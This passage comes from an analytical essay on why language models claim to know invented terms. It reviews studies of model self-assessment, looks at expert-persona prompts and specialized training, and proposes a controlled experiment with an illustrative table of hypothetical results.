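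Familiar wording may also make models more confident. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models were confident they could solve. The researchers then swapped technical terms for equivalent ones, translated the instructions into another language and changed the numbers by about 15%. Given their own altered problems, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each called 79% of them infeasible, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%.

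Kale and Nadadur think the models had memorized the original problems and mistook this for an ability to solve problems of that kind, like a medical student who has memorized old cases and feels ready to diagnose new ones. They also link the effect to standardized jargon and say it is strongest in science and medicine. Their results support this better for science than for medicine, where Mistral's rate was the lowest of its four fields.

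Some of the reversals have a simpler explanation. Changing every number in a problem by 15% can make the numbers inconsistent with one another, in which case a model is right to call the problem infeasible. The researchers checked only about a tenth of the altered problems by hand. They also made all the changes together, so we can't tell how much the unfamiliar terms contributed.

None of these four studies of self-assessment was designed to measure whether models accept invented terms. They give reasons to distrust what models report about their own competence, but they don't show that a model that rates its competence higher overclaims more. Münch and colleagues did combine ratings with foils, but the models rated their knowledge of each species, not of microbiology as a whole.

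### Telling a model that it is an expert

People often begin a chatbot request with an instruction such as "You are an expert in finance". This changes how the model presents itself without adding to its knowledge, so it may have a similar effect to the easy geography quiz that made people feel more expert. If so, the model should accept more invented finance terms with the instruction than without it.

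Telling a model to answer as an expert could make it overclaim more or less. Experts rarely write "I have never heard of this" in textbooks, so a model that imitates expert writing may be more likely to define a term that doesn't exist. But an expert who answers questions from the public may be quick to point out that a term doesn't exist, and a model could imitate that too. The effect might therefore depend on whether the prompt describes a lecturer, a consultant or a fact-checker.

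An increase in overclaiming would not necessarily show self-inference either. The geography quiz gave people evidence about their own knowledge, and they drew a conclusion from it. Telling a model to be an expert assigns it a role, which is closer to asking people to answer *as if* they were applying for a job. That request led people to claim more knowledge without giving them any reason to think they had it.

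A more faithful version would give the model ten easy finance questions, confirm that its answers were right, and then ask about "annualized credit" in the same conversation. A hard quiz and an easy quiz on an unrelated subject would serve as comparisons. If the easy finance quiz led the model to claim knowledge of more made-up finance terms but not more made-up biology terms, the model would be behaving as people do when they infer that they know a subject.

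*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* assigned personas to its models to stand in for different participants, and the pattern of overconfidence was similar with and without them. This is weak evidence about experts and novices, because the personas were meant to add variety, not to make a model feel or sound more knowledgeable.

### Is specialized training like a first course?

Atir and Dunning think the students in the introductory finance class overclaimed partly because they had learned a schema, and the same could be true of BioMistral and SaulLM. A model trained on thousands of court decisions has learned that Latin phrases name legal doctrines and that a definition usually mentions property, procedure or the parties to a case. This is enough for it to write a convincing account of the invented term "reversion nullius".

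MedGemma would then resemble the practicing doctors, and the two models together would fit a curve in which overclaiming rises with a little knowledge and falls with a lot. But the comparison doesn't show that MedGemma had learned more medicine than BioMistral, relative to where each started. Without a measure of what the models know, we could fit almost any result to the curve by deciding afterwards which models count as beginners.

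The analogy between specialized training and a first course is also weak because a first course is short and leaves students with an outline and few details, while specialized training can expose a model to far more text than any student could read, including many rare terms. A model might be more like someone who has read a whole medical library but has never had to admit to a patient that they didn't recognize a drug's name.

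Researchers could test the schema explanation with existing foils. If BioMistral accepts more foils because it has a better schema, most of the increase should come from invented diseases such as "hemophilia lymphoma" rather than blended words such as "Clutterine". If it has just become less likely to decline, acceptance of both sets should rise by similar amounts (measured in standard deviations, because percentages that start high have less room to rise). Jung and Gonen give only an overall average for the specialized models.

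### The missing experiment

A proper test would train copies of one base model on different amounts of text from a field such as medicine. Every copy would get the same total amount of additional text, with medical writing making up 0%, 1%, 10% or 50% of it and ordinary text making up the rest. Keeping the total fixed would separate the effect of medical knowledge from the effect of further training of any kind.

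All the copies would then go through the same assistant training, including the same examples of when to decline. This stage should come last, because otherwise the copies that studied the most medicine might also have forgotten the most about declining. Another set of copies would study law in the same proportions, and every copy would answer questions about both fields.

The researchers would need several kinds of items:

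- common medical terms, which every copy has probably met
- rare medical terms that appear in the medical texts
- rare medical terms that the researchers have removed from all the training text
- foils with meaningful parts, and foils without them

The removed terms are the most useful addition. They are real, but the model has never read them, so they should be as unfamiliar as the foils. If a copy accepts both equally often, it is responding to a term's familiarity and has no separate way to detect that a term doesn't exist. The researchers could make the foils from real medicine names, as *HalluLens* does, and keep them private until the experiment ends.

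Each copy would rate every term from 0 to 6, as people do, and explain the term's meaning in a separate conversation. Experts would check the explanations of real terms for accuracy, since a confident but false account of a real disease shouldn't count as knowledge. A separate medical exam would measure how much each copy had learned, and each copy would also rate its knowledge of medicine before seeing any terms.

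The model would answer the same questions with no framing, as a novice, as a medical expert, as a legal expert, and after an easy medical quiz. Comparing the two expert framings would show whether they affect claims only in the relevant field or make the model more assertive about everything.

The table shows one possible set of results without any framing, with made-up numbers.

| Medical training | Real terms claimed | Foils claimed | d′ | c, reversed |
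|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| A little | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| A lot | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

In this example, a little training makes the model much more likely to claim medical terms but hardly better at telling which ones are real, as a first course seems to do for people. A lot of training makes it much more accurate. But if the copy with the most training claimed only 47% of the real terms along with 20% of the foils, its d′ would be about the same as with no training, and its lower rate on foils would come only from being more cautious about claiming terms.

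If an expert framing affects models the way feeling expert appears to affect people, it should mainly raise the reversed c. It should also increase claims to know foils less in a model that has had extensive medical training, because real expertise protected people most when they also felt expert. If the framing lowered d′, that would suggest a different effect, such as the model answering authoritatively instead of using its knowledge.

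Testing each copy on hundreds of foils would make its score precise but would not show how much copies trained the same way differ by chance. The experiment would therefore need several copies at each level of training, which is practical with small models. A few larger copies would then show whether any peak in overclaiming comes at the same medical exam score as in the small models or after the same amount of medical reading.
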